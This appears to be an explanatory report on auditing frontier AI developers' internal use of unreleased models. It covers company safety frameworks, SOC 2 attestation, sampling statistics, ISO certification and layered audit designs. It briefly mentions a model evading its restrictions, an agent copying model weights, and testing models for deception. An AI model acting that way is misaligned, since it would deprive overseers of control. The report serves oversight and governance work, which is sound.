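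However, Apollo's separation would take time. A board could not meet for every checkpoint, so the company would probably send it only the ones that someone at the company considered important. An auditor should therefore also look at a few models that never reached the board.

### What three developers have committed to

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Eight of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting a model's development as well as its release. These three differ in how they treat internal use.

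Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. A model used only internally qualifies for inclusion if the company determines that it could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research, and that these risks "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. When Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about an internal model whose risks it has not yet analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If it started using a qualifying model internally between reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. About once a year, an outside reviewer is to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

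The 30-day count starts only when Anthropic makes its determination, so the company misses no deadline if staff never discuss whether a model qualifies, or spend three months discussing it. The policy requires Risk Reports to cover at least any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But this minimum may not yet apply to any model, because in the company's September measurements Claude worked with full autonomy on none of the sampled tasks. The auditor should ask for a dated determination on every model in the register, including those that Anthropic decided did not qualify.

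The current policy also promises less in one respect than the original did. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. One recommendation is that strong internal controls should prevent even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on using models. An auditor checking compliance would have no reason to test for such controls, because Anthropic has not promised them.

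OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches its "High" capability threshold. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards against the associated risks even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The framework can also apply to a major agent that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require, so an auditor would check who accepted or rejected each recommendation and why.

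*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since an auditor could at least check whether OpenAI had assessed a model against the thresholds and whether the advisory group had considered the safeguards. But the auditor could not tell from the framework how good the safeguards had to be.

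OpenAI now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses as its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice and to explain how it meets Californian law. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two documents overlap only in part, so an auditor and OpenAI would have to agree at the start on which one supplies the criteria. Otherwise, a breach of a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* might go unreported.

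Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. Some concern machine-learning research and misalignment, which matter inside the company whether or not it releases the model. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews (reviews of a structured argument that a risk is acceptable) from public launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach advanced levels in machine-learning research. This commitment is useful because it puts a review before internal use, but an auditor would need to know what counts as "large-scale", as with "extensively" in the Illinois Act.

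### Wording that nobody can test

All three companies qualify their statements about using outside evaluators, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote the qualifying phrases. The table lists these and some other phrases that are too loose to audit, with illustrative replacements.

| Developer | Published wording | Problem for an auditor | Wording an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind | External evaluations "as appropriate" | Nobody has to decide whether one is appropriate | For each model, a named officer commissions an outside evaluation or signs a reason for not doing so |
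| OpenAI | Independent evaluation "when available and feasible" | The company need not search, and sets no limit on acceptable cost or delay | The company asks three qualified evaluators and keeps their replies |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | No stated level of risk or confidence | Before use begins, the advisory group records what risk remains and why it is acceptable |
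| Anthropic | Risks that "significantly exceed" those of earlier models | The company decides when to make the comparison | An officer records yes or no within seven days of a model's first use |
| Anthropic | An internal review "regularly" | No interval | An internal review every six months |

Companies have a legitimate reason to prefer loose wording, because they can breach a precise rule without affecting safety. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed its teams to produce better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track its compliance better. Although three days probably made no difference to safety, an auditor would have had to record the delay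 as a breach unless the policy had only required evaluations "regularly".

Most of the replacements in the table leave the judgement with the company but require someone to make it by a certain time and write down the reason. An auditor could then check that the right person decided before the model went into use. The reason might still be poor, but readers of the audit report would at least learn that the company had skipped outside evaluation for, say, seven of nine models. They could not learn this if the rule only required evaluation "as appropriate".

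Precise rules can also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were minor, but others altered the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect conclusions about governance to stay valid longer than conclusions about models, because companies seldom change their governance structures. That may be true of boards and committees, but Anthropic's policy changed often. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result.

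An auditor has to judge each decision against the version of the policy in force on the day it was made. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve each change and the company to publish it by the day it takes effect, so the auditor can check both. The company would still pass these checks if the board loosened a threshold one day before a model would have crossed it, so the auditor should also report the date of the change next to the date of the model's test results.

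## How does a SOC 2-style attestation work?

Technology companies that store other firms' data already commission SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over security and related matters. Customers can read the report instead of each sending their own inspectors. An AI developer could commission the same kind of examination of its rules for unreleased models. Suppose a developer made 40 internal deployments during the year and commissions an examination of a single rule, "no internal deployment without prior written approval".

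The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, publishes the attestation standards, which set the procedure for a SOC 2, and the Trust Services Criteria, which are the benchmarks. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes the attestation standards as layered, with one section that applies to every attestation engagement and others that depend on the level of service. Their international counterpart is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* says the main American sections are based on it, so the two procedures are similar. Competent people who aren't accountants can also use the international standard if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. That could matter for AI, since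 most people who understand these models well have never trained as auditors.

### Accepting the work

Before accepting the job, an auditor working under the IAASB standard must be independent and competent, expect to be able to get the evidence, and find the criteria suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The developer's rule is incomplete because it doesn't specify who may approve a deployment or what counts as one. The auditor might be able to use this version: "Before any agent, or anyone outside the training team, first runs a checkpoint, a safety officer who did not build the model signs an approval naming that checkpoint." The report's intended readers must also have access to the criteria, so the developer could not keep this wording from them.

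The standard gives the auditor some protection against a difficult client. If the developer refuses at the outset to show its access logs, and the auditor believes this would make it impossible to reach a conclusion, the auditor must turn the work down unless a law requires it. The client also can't freely change the terms later. If the auditor finds an unapproved deployment in August and managers then ask for the audit to cover only the period from September, the auditor should refuse unless the managers have a reasonable justification. Even if they do, the auditor may not disregard the August evidence.

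An accounting firm would probably need an outside expert to understand the developer's systems. It may use one if it evaluates the expert's competence and objectivity, but the partner in charge remains responsible for the conclusion. The firm must also keep working papers from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could understand what it did and why. Keeping these papers could be awkward in Illinois, where the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, so the two sides should agree in advance on what the auditor can keep.

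### Choosing the level of assurance and the type of report

The auditor and the developer also agree at the start on how much confidence the report should provide. A SOC 2 is a reasonable assurance engagement, which American accountants call an examination. In this kind of engagement, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the approval control worked throughout the year in all material respects.

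In a limited assurance engagement, called a review in America, the auditor does less work. With 40 deployments, the auditor might interview the safety officer, look at the monthly totals and read five of the approvals. The auditor then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the developer's statement was materially wrong. The IAASB standard requires the auditor to state in the report that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. An auditor might also give both levels in one report, with reasonable assurance that approvals came before first use and only limited assurance about how well the company monitors its agents.

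Neither level of assurance corresponds to a numerical confidence such as 95%, and two competent auditors could disagree about how much testing "reasonable assurance" requires.

Auditors can also do work that provides no assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the auditor agree on a list of checks, and the auditor reports what each one found without giving an opinion. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022), which represents American audit firms, told the US audit regulator in a comment letter that the parties to a contract may agree that such a list meets their needs, even if the contract uses the word "audit". A company that signed the White House accord could therefore commission a short list of checks and call it an external audit, unless the government objects.

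A SOC 2 report also comes in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of one date, say 30 June. The auditor would read the approval rule, look at the software that enforces it and perhaps follow one deployment from request to first use. This could reveal a design flaw, such as the head of research being able to overrule the safety officer without leaving a record. But the auditor would not learn whether staff obtained the other 39 approvals.

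A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. It is more useful for anyone who wants to know what the developer actually did, but it takes longer. An auditor hired in December 2026 could report on the controls' design within weeks, but could issue a Type 2 report only after the controls had been running for some months. By the time it came out, staff might be using newer models that it didn't cover.

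Some important controls may never operate during the period. If the developer withdrew no models that year, the auditor has no withdrawal order to examine. According to the audit firm Schellman, the AICPA's 2022 guide to SOC 2 covers how auditors should assess this situation, report it and explain its possible effect on their opinion. A developer could hold a drill to give the auditor evidence, in which staff withdraw a harmless test model and the auditor measures how long all use takes to stop.

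### The system description and management's assertion

The developer's managers write the description of the system. Auditors use the AICPA's description criteria to judge that description, and the separate Trust Services Criteria to judge how well the controls are designed and how well they work (Blanco-Best, *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, 2022). Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two of the nine description criteria, new at the time, which require a company to disclose its principal commitments to customers and its system incidents. By analogy, the AI developer would have to disclose its promise that a safety officer approves every internal deployment, along with any serious incident involving one of the models.

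The developer's description of its system also sets the boundary of the audit. Suppose the developer has a main computing cluster and a smaller one that one team uses for experiments, and the description covers only the main one. If the description made that boundary clear, the auditor could correctly report that all 40 deployments had approval even while the other team was running several unapproved models. Readers should therefore check the boundary before reading the auditor's opinion.

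Subcontractors raise a similar problem, because a developer may keep its models on a cloud provider's computers, where the provider's own staff may be able to reach them. The developer can include the provider in the audit, and then the provider makes its own assertion and the auditor tests its controls too. More often companies "carve out" the provider. The description then names the service and lists the controls the developer assumes the provider has, but the auditor doesn't test them. To learn about those controls, a reader needs the provider's own SOC 2 report and has to check that it covers the same service and months. Carving out a cloud provider may be sensible, since many other customers already scrutinise it. Carving out a small contractor whose staff test unreleased models would be harder to justify, because few others are likely to be checking it.

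Managers would then sign a written assertion that the description is fair and that, from January to December, the approval control was suitably designed and worked. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* defines a SOC 2 as an assertion-based examination. Since 2022 American accountants have also been able to do a direct examination, in which, according to MNCPA's *Providing flexibility to CPAs*, the company need not evaluate its own controls or give the accountant a written assertion. This could help if a regulator wanted an audit and managers refused to vouch for their own controls. But an assertion is worth having, because managers have to investigate before they sign it and are on record if it turns out to be false.

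### Assessing the risks and testing the approvals

The auditor now considers how the assertion could be wrong. An engineer might bypass the software. The officer might sign after staff had begun using the model and backdate the form. An approval might name one checkpoint while staff ran a later one. The officer might also have helped build the model. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* notes that the AICPA's 2022 guidance emphasises this last risk, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. The auditor must also ask managers whether they know of any actual or suspected intentional misstatement. Few guilty managers would admit to one, but asking is still useful because a lie to the auditor is easier to prove later than a failure to volunteer the information.

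The auditor then tests the control, usually by several methods. With inquiry, the auditor might ask the safety officer how approvals work, and separately ask engineers what they do when they need a model tonight and the officer is on holiday. Staff may describe the written rule rather than what they do in practice, so under the IAASB standard an auditor giving reasonable assurance can't rely on inquiry alone to establish that a control is in place. Observation means watching the officer handle a real request, although people tend to be more careful when an auditor is present.

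Inspection gives better evidence here. For each deployment in the sample, the auditor gets the signed approval, checks that it names the right checkpoint, and compares its time with the first use in the access log. The auditor should take the approval time from the system that stored it, because anybody can type an earlier date on a form. In reperformance, the auditor carries out the control independently. If the developer's compliance team matches approvals to first uses every month, the auditor could repeat the matching for March from the raw logs and compare the results.

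If software blocks any checkpoint that lacks an approval, the auditor can test the block, for example by asking an engineer to try to start a harmless dummy model without approval. Software usually applies the same rule every time, so a few such tests can reveal more than a large sample of forms, but only if nobody changed the software during the year. The auditor therefore also needs to know who could have switched the block off and whether the system would have recorded it.

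Auditors have to resolve conflicts in the evidence. If the officer says she approved every model before it was used, but the log shows a model in use two days before her signature, the auditor can't simply choose the more convenient account. The standard requires auditors to consider all relevant evidence, including evidence that contradicts the client.

### What a sample of 25 can miss

Auditors rarely check everything, and the standards leave the size of the sample to their judgement. Suppose that staff skipped one of the 40 approvals, nobody has noticed, and the auditor picks 25 deployments at random. The auditor will miss the failure if it is among the 15 left out, so the chance of missing it is 15/40, or 37.5%. (This assumes that the list of 40 is complete, which is a separate problem.)

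The chance of missing every failure falls quickly as the number of failures rises. With two skipped approvals, both would have to be among the 15 unchecked deployments, and the probability of that is 15/40 × 14/39, or 13.5%. With three it is 4.6%. Finding nothing wrong in 25 deployments is therefore fairly good evidence that staff did not skip three or more approvals, but weak evidence that they skipped none. To cut the chance of missing a single failure to 5%, the auditor would have to check 38 of the 40. It then makes sense to check all of them, especially as the main work is comparing two times for each deployment.

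Random selection may not be the best use of 25 tests. Staff are probably more likely to skip an approval when they are in a hurry to use an important new model, and a random sample has a 37.5% chance of leaving out the most important model of the year. The auditor could instead test all eight of the riskiest deployments and pick the other 17 at random from the remaining 32. The auditor would then find any skipped approval among the eight, but the chance of missing a single skipped approval among the other 32 would rise to 15/32, or 47%. This seems a good trade if the auditor can tell which deployments are risky and does not leave that choice to the developer.

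Some controls operate far too often for anyone to check each case by hand. A developer might grant its agents 10,000 permissions in a year, each of which needs approval. Let *p* be the share of grants that lack one. When the population is large, each randomly chosen grant has a probability of about 1 − *p* of being in order, so the probability that *n* of them are all in order is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

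The auditor tests *n* grants and finds no exceptions. To get an upper bound on *p*, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. This means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Any higher failure rate would have made the clean result even less likely, so statisticians call this the 95% upper bound.

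| Grants tested, with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Unapproved grants this would allow among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 1,130 |
| 59 | 5.0% | About 500 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 100 |

The 11% figure is an upper bound on the share of grants that lack approval, not an estimate of it. When an auditor finds nothing wrong in 25 grants, the true rate may well be zero, but the sample alone can't rule out 10%. The formula is too pessimistic for the 40 internal deployments, because the auditor has seen more than half of them. The exact calculation above shows that three failures are unlikely, which leaves at most two in 40, or 5%.

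Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure can do. If a company pays 1% of its invoices without approval, it will probably lose a small amount of money, roughly in proportion to the number of unapproved invoices. With unapproved permissions, 99 could be harmless and the hundredth could let an agent copy the model's weights. If there were 10,000 permissions, an auditor who tested 299 and found no failures still could not rule out a hundred unapproved ones, any of which might be the serious one. To have a 95% chance of catching a single unapproved permission among the 10,000, the auditor would need to check 9,500 of them.

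Auditors shouldn't rely on sampling for controls like this. A computer can compare all 10,000 grants with the approvals, and people can then investigate the mismatches. But a program that matches times can't detect whether an officer signed without reading the request. A sensible auditor might therefore use the computer to check that every grant has an approval, and use the time saved to read the approvals for the most dangerous permissions.

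### From exceptions to an opinion

Suppose the auditor finds that staff started using a model on 3 May but the officer didn't sign the approval until 5 May. This is an exception, meaning that a control did not operate as described. The auditor should find out why it happened and whether the same cause could have affected other deployments. If the officer was ill that week and had no deputy, the auditor should check every deployment from that week. Only 15 of the year's deployments remain unchecked, so it makes sense to check them all.

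The exception does not automatically change the opinion. In *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the accounting firm Baker Tilly explains that the opinion depends on whether a company's controls materially meet the criteria. One control can fail while others still meet the criterion, for instance if the software had limited the unapproved model to five testers until the officer signed. A Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results, so readers can see the exception even if the opinion is clean. They should read this list because the opinion alone may not show an event that matters to them.

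The definition of a material failure is therefore crucial. One late approval in 40 is a failure rate of 2.5%, which an accountant used to checking invoices might think trivial. The auditor and the developer could agree at the start that some failures are material however few there are, such as any unapproved use of a model that can do most of a researcher's job. The AICPA's guide advises on qualitative assessments of materiality, so this would not be a big change for accountants.

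Before finishing, the auditor asks managers to confirm in writing that they have handed over all the relevant information they know of. If they refuse, or the auditor has reason to doubt their integrity, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust everything else they provided. The auditor also has to respond to relevant facts that emerge before the report date. If an employee reveals in February that staff skipped an approval the previous October, the auditor must take that into account even though the year under review is over. After the report date, the auditor has no duty to keep looking.

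The auditor can then reach one of four conclusions. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The assertion is correct in all material respects | All the approvals came before first use |
| Qualified | Something material is wrong or missing, but the effect is contained | One team used four models before approval, and the other teams followed the rule |
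| Adverse | The assertion is materially wrong and the problem is pervasive | Half of the deployments had no approval |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive | The company had deleted six months of access logs |

An auditor writes a qualified opinion in the form "except for", followed by the problem, which can make a serious problem sound mild. In the table's example, the four models might have been the company's four most capable, so a reader should pay more attention to what follows "except for" than to the rest of the sentence.

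A SOC 2 report is for restricted use. The company gives it, usually under a confidentiality agreement, to customers, prospective customers and others who know enough about the system to understand it. Accountants offer a SOC 3 report for the public, which covers similar topics but leaves out the detailed tests and results. If the developer in the example published only a SOC 3-style report with a clean opinion, the public would not learn about the late approval in May. The redacted copy that Illinois requires could be more informative, depending on how much the developer redacts.

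### The certificates developers already hold

According to stateofai.pages.dev, a secondary compilation, OpenAI had a SOC 2 Type 2 report for January to June 2025, and by April 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held or were pursuing certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Even so, accountants probably haven't checked how these companies use their unreleased models.

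A developer could ask for a SOC 2 examination of its research division, since AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) describes the criteria as suitable for controls across an entire company or in one part of it. But the criteria concern information and systems "used to provide products or services", and a company normally commissions a SOC 2 because its customers want to know that their data is safe. It therefore tends to limit the examination to the products it sells. That would leave out a model that only researchers use, unless the company chose to include it.

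If researchers and product engineers log in through the same system, the auditor's tests of passwords and of how quickly departing staff lose access would provide some evidence about both groups. Tests of physical security at a shared data centre might do the same. But none of these tests would show who approved a model's internal use. To find out whether a particular report covers such approvals, a reader needs the system description, which the company normally shares only in confidence. Without it, the safest assumption is that internal research use is out of scope.

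An ISO certificate, by contrast, covers an organisation's *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which it sets objectives, assesses risks, checks its own performance and corrects its mistakes. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI. A certification body audits the company and, if the system meets the standard, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between.

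The difference would matter for the late approval in May. An accountant doing a Type 2 examination would report it as an exception, and readers of the full report would see it. A certification auditor might never see it, because a certification audit does not include an opinion on whether each control worked throughout a stated period. An auditor who did see it would check whether the company had noticed the lapse, found the cause and fixed it. If so, the company could keep its certificate, which would not mention the lapse.

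Certification has some advantages over attestation. A certification audit is designed to detect when a company never reviews its own failures, and such a company may do badly next year even if it handles every approval correctly this year. Unlike the current SOC 2 criteria, ISO/IEC 42001 also deals directly with AI, including how an organisation assesses the impact of its systems and manages them over their life. The company chooses the scope of an ISO certificate too, and the certificate has to state it. A scope such as "the development and provision of" a named product would not make clear whether a model that the company never sells is included, so a reader would have to ask.

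An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope included research would be some evidence that the company has a process for deciding on the use of unreleased models. A Type 2 report on the approval control would be better evidence that staff followed that process.

### The missing criteria for AI

An auditor doing a SOC 2 examination of internal deployment would find few suitable benchmarks. The current criteria date from 2017, and none is specific to AI. The AICPA updated its guidance in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a guide from the compliance software company Secureframe, counts 61 criteria, of which 33 deal with security and apply to every SOC 2.

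Audit firms have therefore tried to fit AI into the existing criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* takes the general internal-control framework that the criteria draw on and adds AI risks to its components, such as the control environment and risk assessment. The closest match for the approval rule is the single criterion on change management, which covers how a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems. According to stateofai.pages.dev, the gaps auditors are flagging in 2026 include model deployments that bypass change management and model versions that lack a unique identifier. This is a weak source, but both problems would be familiar to anyone trying to audit internal deployments.

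The existing criteria can be applied to AI in this way because a new model is a change to a system and the AICPA has always expected auditors to use judgement, as its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states. But a criterion written for ordinary software doesn't help an auditor decide whether a retrained model is a new one, or whether a company should test it for deception before staff use it.

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft covers AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train a model), training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Fitzgerald notes that the draft would cut the total number of criteria from 61 to 50 but increase those on change management from one to three, and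 would set more specific expectations for authorising, testing and approving changes. The change management criteria would be useful for the approval rule.

However, the AI material appears only in "points of focus", which an auditor may consider when judging whether a company meets a criterion but which are not requirements. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI language under 17 of the 50 proposed criteria. Auditors would therefore have plenty of prompts to ask about AI, but a company could meet all 50 criteria without addressing every point of focus. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being developed. The topics in Umesh's list mostly concern a company that uses AI to serve its customers, and none is specifically about who may use an unreleased model inside the company that built it.

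The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, one day before the Illinois audit requirement starts. The timing appears to be a coincidence, but it means the first Illinois auditors could use the new criteria, though they would still need to judge the developer against its own safety framework.

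The AICPA is also revising the underlying attestation standards, partly to deal with new kinds of assurance. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* reports that the proposal includes two new subject-specific sections, both on sustainability, and would take effect in June 2029. Accountants who audit AI governance would still have to use the general sections.

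The AICPA's guide also provides for a "SOC 2+" examination, in which the auditor reports on both the Trust Services Criteria and an additional set of criteria from elsewhere. In October 2026, the institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines a SOC 2 with that company's own standard, AIUC-1. The partners describe it as a review of business risk, which suggests that it is meant to help companies decide whether to buy or rely on an AI agent, rather than to serve the public's interest in how a developer uses a model it doesn't sell.

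A developer could take the same approach now, without waiting for the AICPA, by using its own safety framework as the additional criteria. The auditor could test the approval rule exactly as in the example. But suitable criteria have to be complete and neutral, and the developer would have written these itself. An auditor who took this requirement seriously might have to decline to give an opinion on parts of the framework that are too vague to audit until the developer had rewritten them.

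## How do layered audits and assurance levels fit together?

An accountant's report on the approval rule doesn't show whether the model was dangerous or whether the software around it would have contained it. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to combine audits of different things and to grade how much confidence the result supports.

### The company, the model and its applications

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three layers. A governance audit checks whether the company manages risk adequately, who is responsible for what, and whether staff keep a dated record of how they designed, trained and tested the model. A model audit, done after initial training but before release, tests how well the model performs, how truthful it is, how it copes with unexpected inputs and how easily someone could extract its training data. An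 application audit checks whether a product built on the model has a lawful purpose that suits the model, and how the product affects people.

Each audit supplies evidence for the others. Suppose another company builds a medical chatbot on the model. The governance auditor has made the model's developer define what the model should and shouldn't be used for, so the application auditor can check whether medical advice is an intended use. If the model auditor reported that the model invents drug doses, the application auditor checks whether the chatbot's designers accounted for this. The application auditor's logs of the chatbot's mistakes go to the model's developer, who should use them to improve the model and correct its documentation. The governance auditor then checks that the developer has a procedure for doing so.

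This scheme fits badly when a developer uses a model only internally. There is no release date to prompt a model audit and no outside company building a product. The nearest thing to an application is the developer's own coding agent, which may have far more power than a chatbot. Mökander and colleagues expect application auditors to need little access, since they can often rely on public claims and user instructions, but an internal agent may have neither. They also recommend application audits only for selected products, so an internal agent might never get one.

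The governance audit fits much better. They want it to cover safeguards on risky projects that a company would rather not discuss publicly, so they would give governance auditors the deepest access, to facilities, documents, staff and information about training. They call this "white-box" access, a term other researchers use for access to a model's internals, including its weights.

Auditors could close the gap at the application layer by treating each important internal use, such as writing code or generating training data, as an application. Gomez and colleagues offer a neater solution by dividing audits into model, system and governance levels. The system level covers access to unreleased models, logging, monitoring and incident response, all of which an auditor can test whether or not the company ever sells anything. A system-level audit could establish that staff would notice if someone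 got a model to evade its restrictions, but somebody would still have to test the model to find out how often that would happen.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when a correct examination of one part of a company leads to a false conclusion about the whole, and they describe four ways this can happen.

A developer has many models at once, so an auditor may look at the best-behaved one and miss a research version with wider permissions. Settings also change, so an auditor who tested an agent in March knows little about it in April if engineers have since connected it to the internet. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets tools and works unsupervised for hours. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its models' weights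 exposed.

Auditors of governance can make the same mistake by assuming that good paperwork means good controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, and an auditor who read only the registers might well have been satisfied. But its staff had not fixed known vulnerabilities, which the hackers exploited.

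Examining everything in every audit would be impractical, but an auditor can limit the conclusion to what the audit covered, such as the 40 deployments on the main computing cluster. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors list the assumptions a reader must accept before applying the conclusion to the whole company.

### Checks inside the company

A company's own staff can also check each other in layers. In the example of the 40 deployments, the engineers who run the models must get the approvals. Risk and compliance staff help write the rule and, each month, match approvals to first uses. Internal auditors, who do neither job, test whether this matching catches mistakes. The outside auditor comes last and is the only one whose report is for people outside the company.

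Internal auditors differ from compliance staff mainly in their independence from management. In the arrangement Gomez and colleagues describe, the head of internal audit reports directly to the board, which approves a plan of audits, usually for the next 12 months. The plan focuses on the areas where the most risk remains despite the company's controls. In an illustrative plan for an AI developer, internal auditors spend 100 days auditing the company's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities and 80 days auditing its incident response. Because risks at these companies change quickly, Gomez and colleagues recommend revising the plan during the year, and suggest that internal auditors could also do a quick review in six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

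Internal auditors can read sensitive material without it leaving the company, and they get to know how staff really work. But outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. The best-qualified auditors may also come from the safety team, in which case they need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design.

The internal safety teams that companies promised under the White House accord could consist of compliance staff or internal auditors. If a team reports to the managers who decide when to use a model, the outside auditor should audit that team too.

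If a company has proper internal auditors, the outside auditor can save time by using their work. For audits of financial statements, the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) requires the outside auditor to judge whether the internal auditors are objective, competent and systematic, and forbids using their work if they fall short on any of these. The American standard also requires an assessment of competence and objectivity, according to the IIA, the internal auditors' professional body. The idea extends beyond financial statements. An American rule in force until the end of 2016, PCAOB's *AT Section 601 paragraph 44*, directed accountants checking a company's compliance to consider how far its internal auditors monitored that compliance.

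Suppose internal auditors have already checked 30 of the 40 approvals. If they report to the board and did not help design the rule, the outside auditor might recheck five of the 30 and concentrate on the other ten. If they report to the head of research, whose projects the approvals delay, the outside auditor should check all 40. In either case, the outside auditor should personally settle the questions that require the most judgement, such as whether a retrained model counted as new.

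Extra layers add little if compliance staff, internal auditors and the outside auditor all start from the company's register of models. At least one of them should start from usage logs or records of computing power, to find models that nobody registered.

### Compliance, adequacy and the design of a review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses how an outsider could review whether a developer complies with its safety framework, as distinct from whether the framework is adequate.

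A company can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review, or the reverse. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 was a breach that probably did no harm, while its 24-hour test of Mythos Preview went as planned but missed serious problems. To judge whether 24 hours was enough, an auditor would have to know how the model behaved afterwards. Without studying the model, compliance is therefore much easier to review than adequacy. Governance audits, as Mökander and colleagues describe them, should cover both.

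Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds. The table applies them to the earlier example in which staff began using a model on 3 May, two days before the safety officer approved it.

| Kind of information | Examples | What the auditor could learn about the late approval |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, published policies | The safety officer is supposed to approve every model |
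| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails | The officer approved this model on 5 May |
| Operational | Staff interviews, internal messages, watching a task from start to finish | The officer was ill and had no deputy |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, test results, the model itself | Someone first ran the model on 3 May |

The approval email alone would not show the auditor that staff started using the model before it was approved, but comparing the email with the log would. An engineer might mention the early start in an interview, but Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Their paper mentions logs under both procedural and technical information, so the categories overlap, but it rates system logs as highly confidential. A developer that withheld everything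 "technical" to protect its weights would also prevent the auditor from checking when staff first used a model, so it should decide on access to logs and weights separately.

The reviewer also has to make the framework measurable. The easiest method is to grade each commitment as written, for instance as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Readers can easily compare the grades with the published framework, but two reviewers might grade the same vague commitment differently.

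A more precise method is to translate each commitment into an objective and a set of controls that a reviewer can test. One of the paper's mock objectives is that a safety case should stay accurate after deployment. It has five controls, including two designated staff to monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can mark each control as met or not met. But whoever writes the list has to decide what it takes to keep a safety case accurate, which is partly a judgment about adequacy. If the company writes the list and the reviewer tests only what is on it, the company makes that judgment about its own controls.

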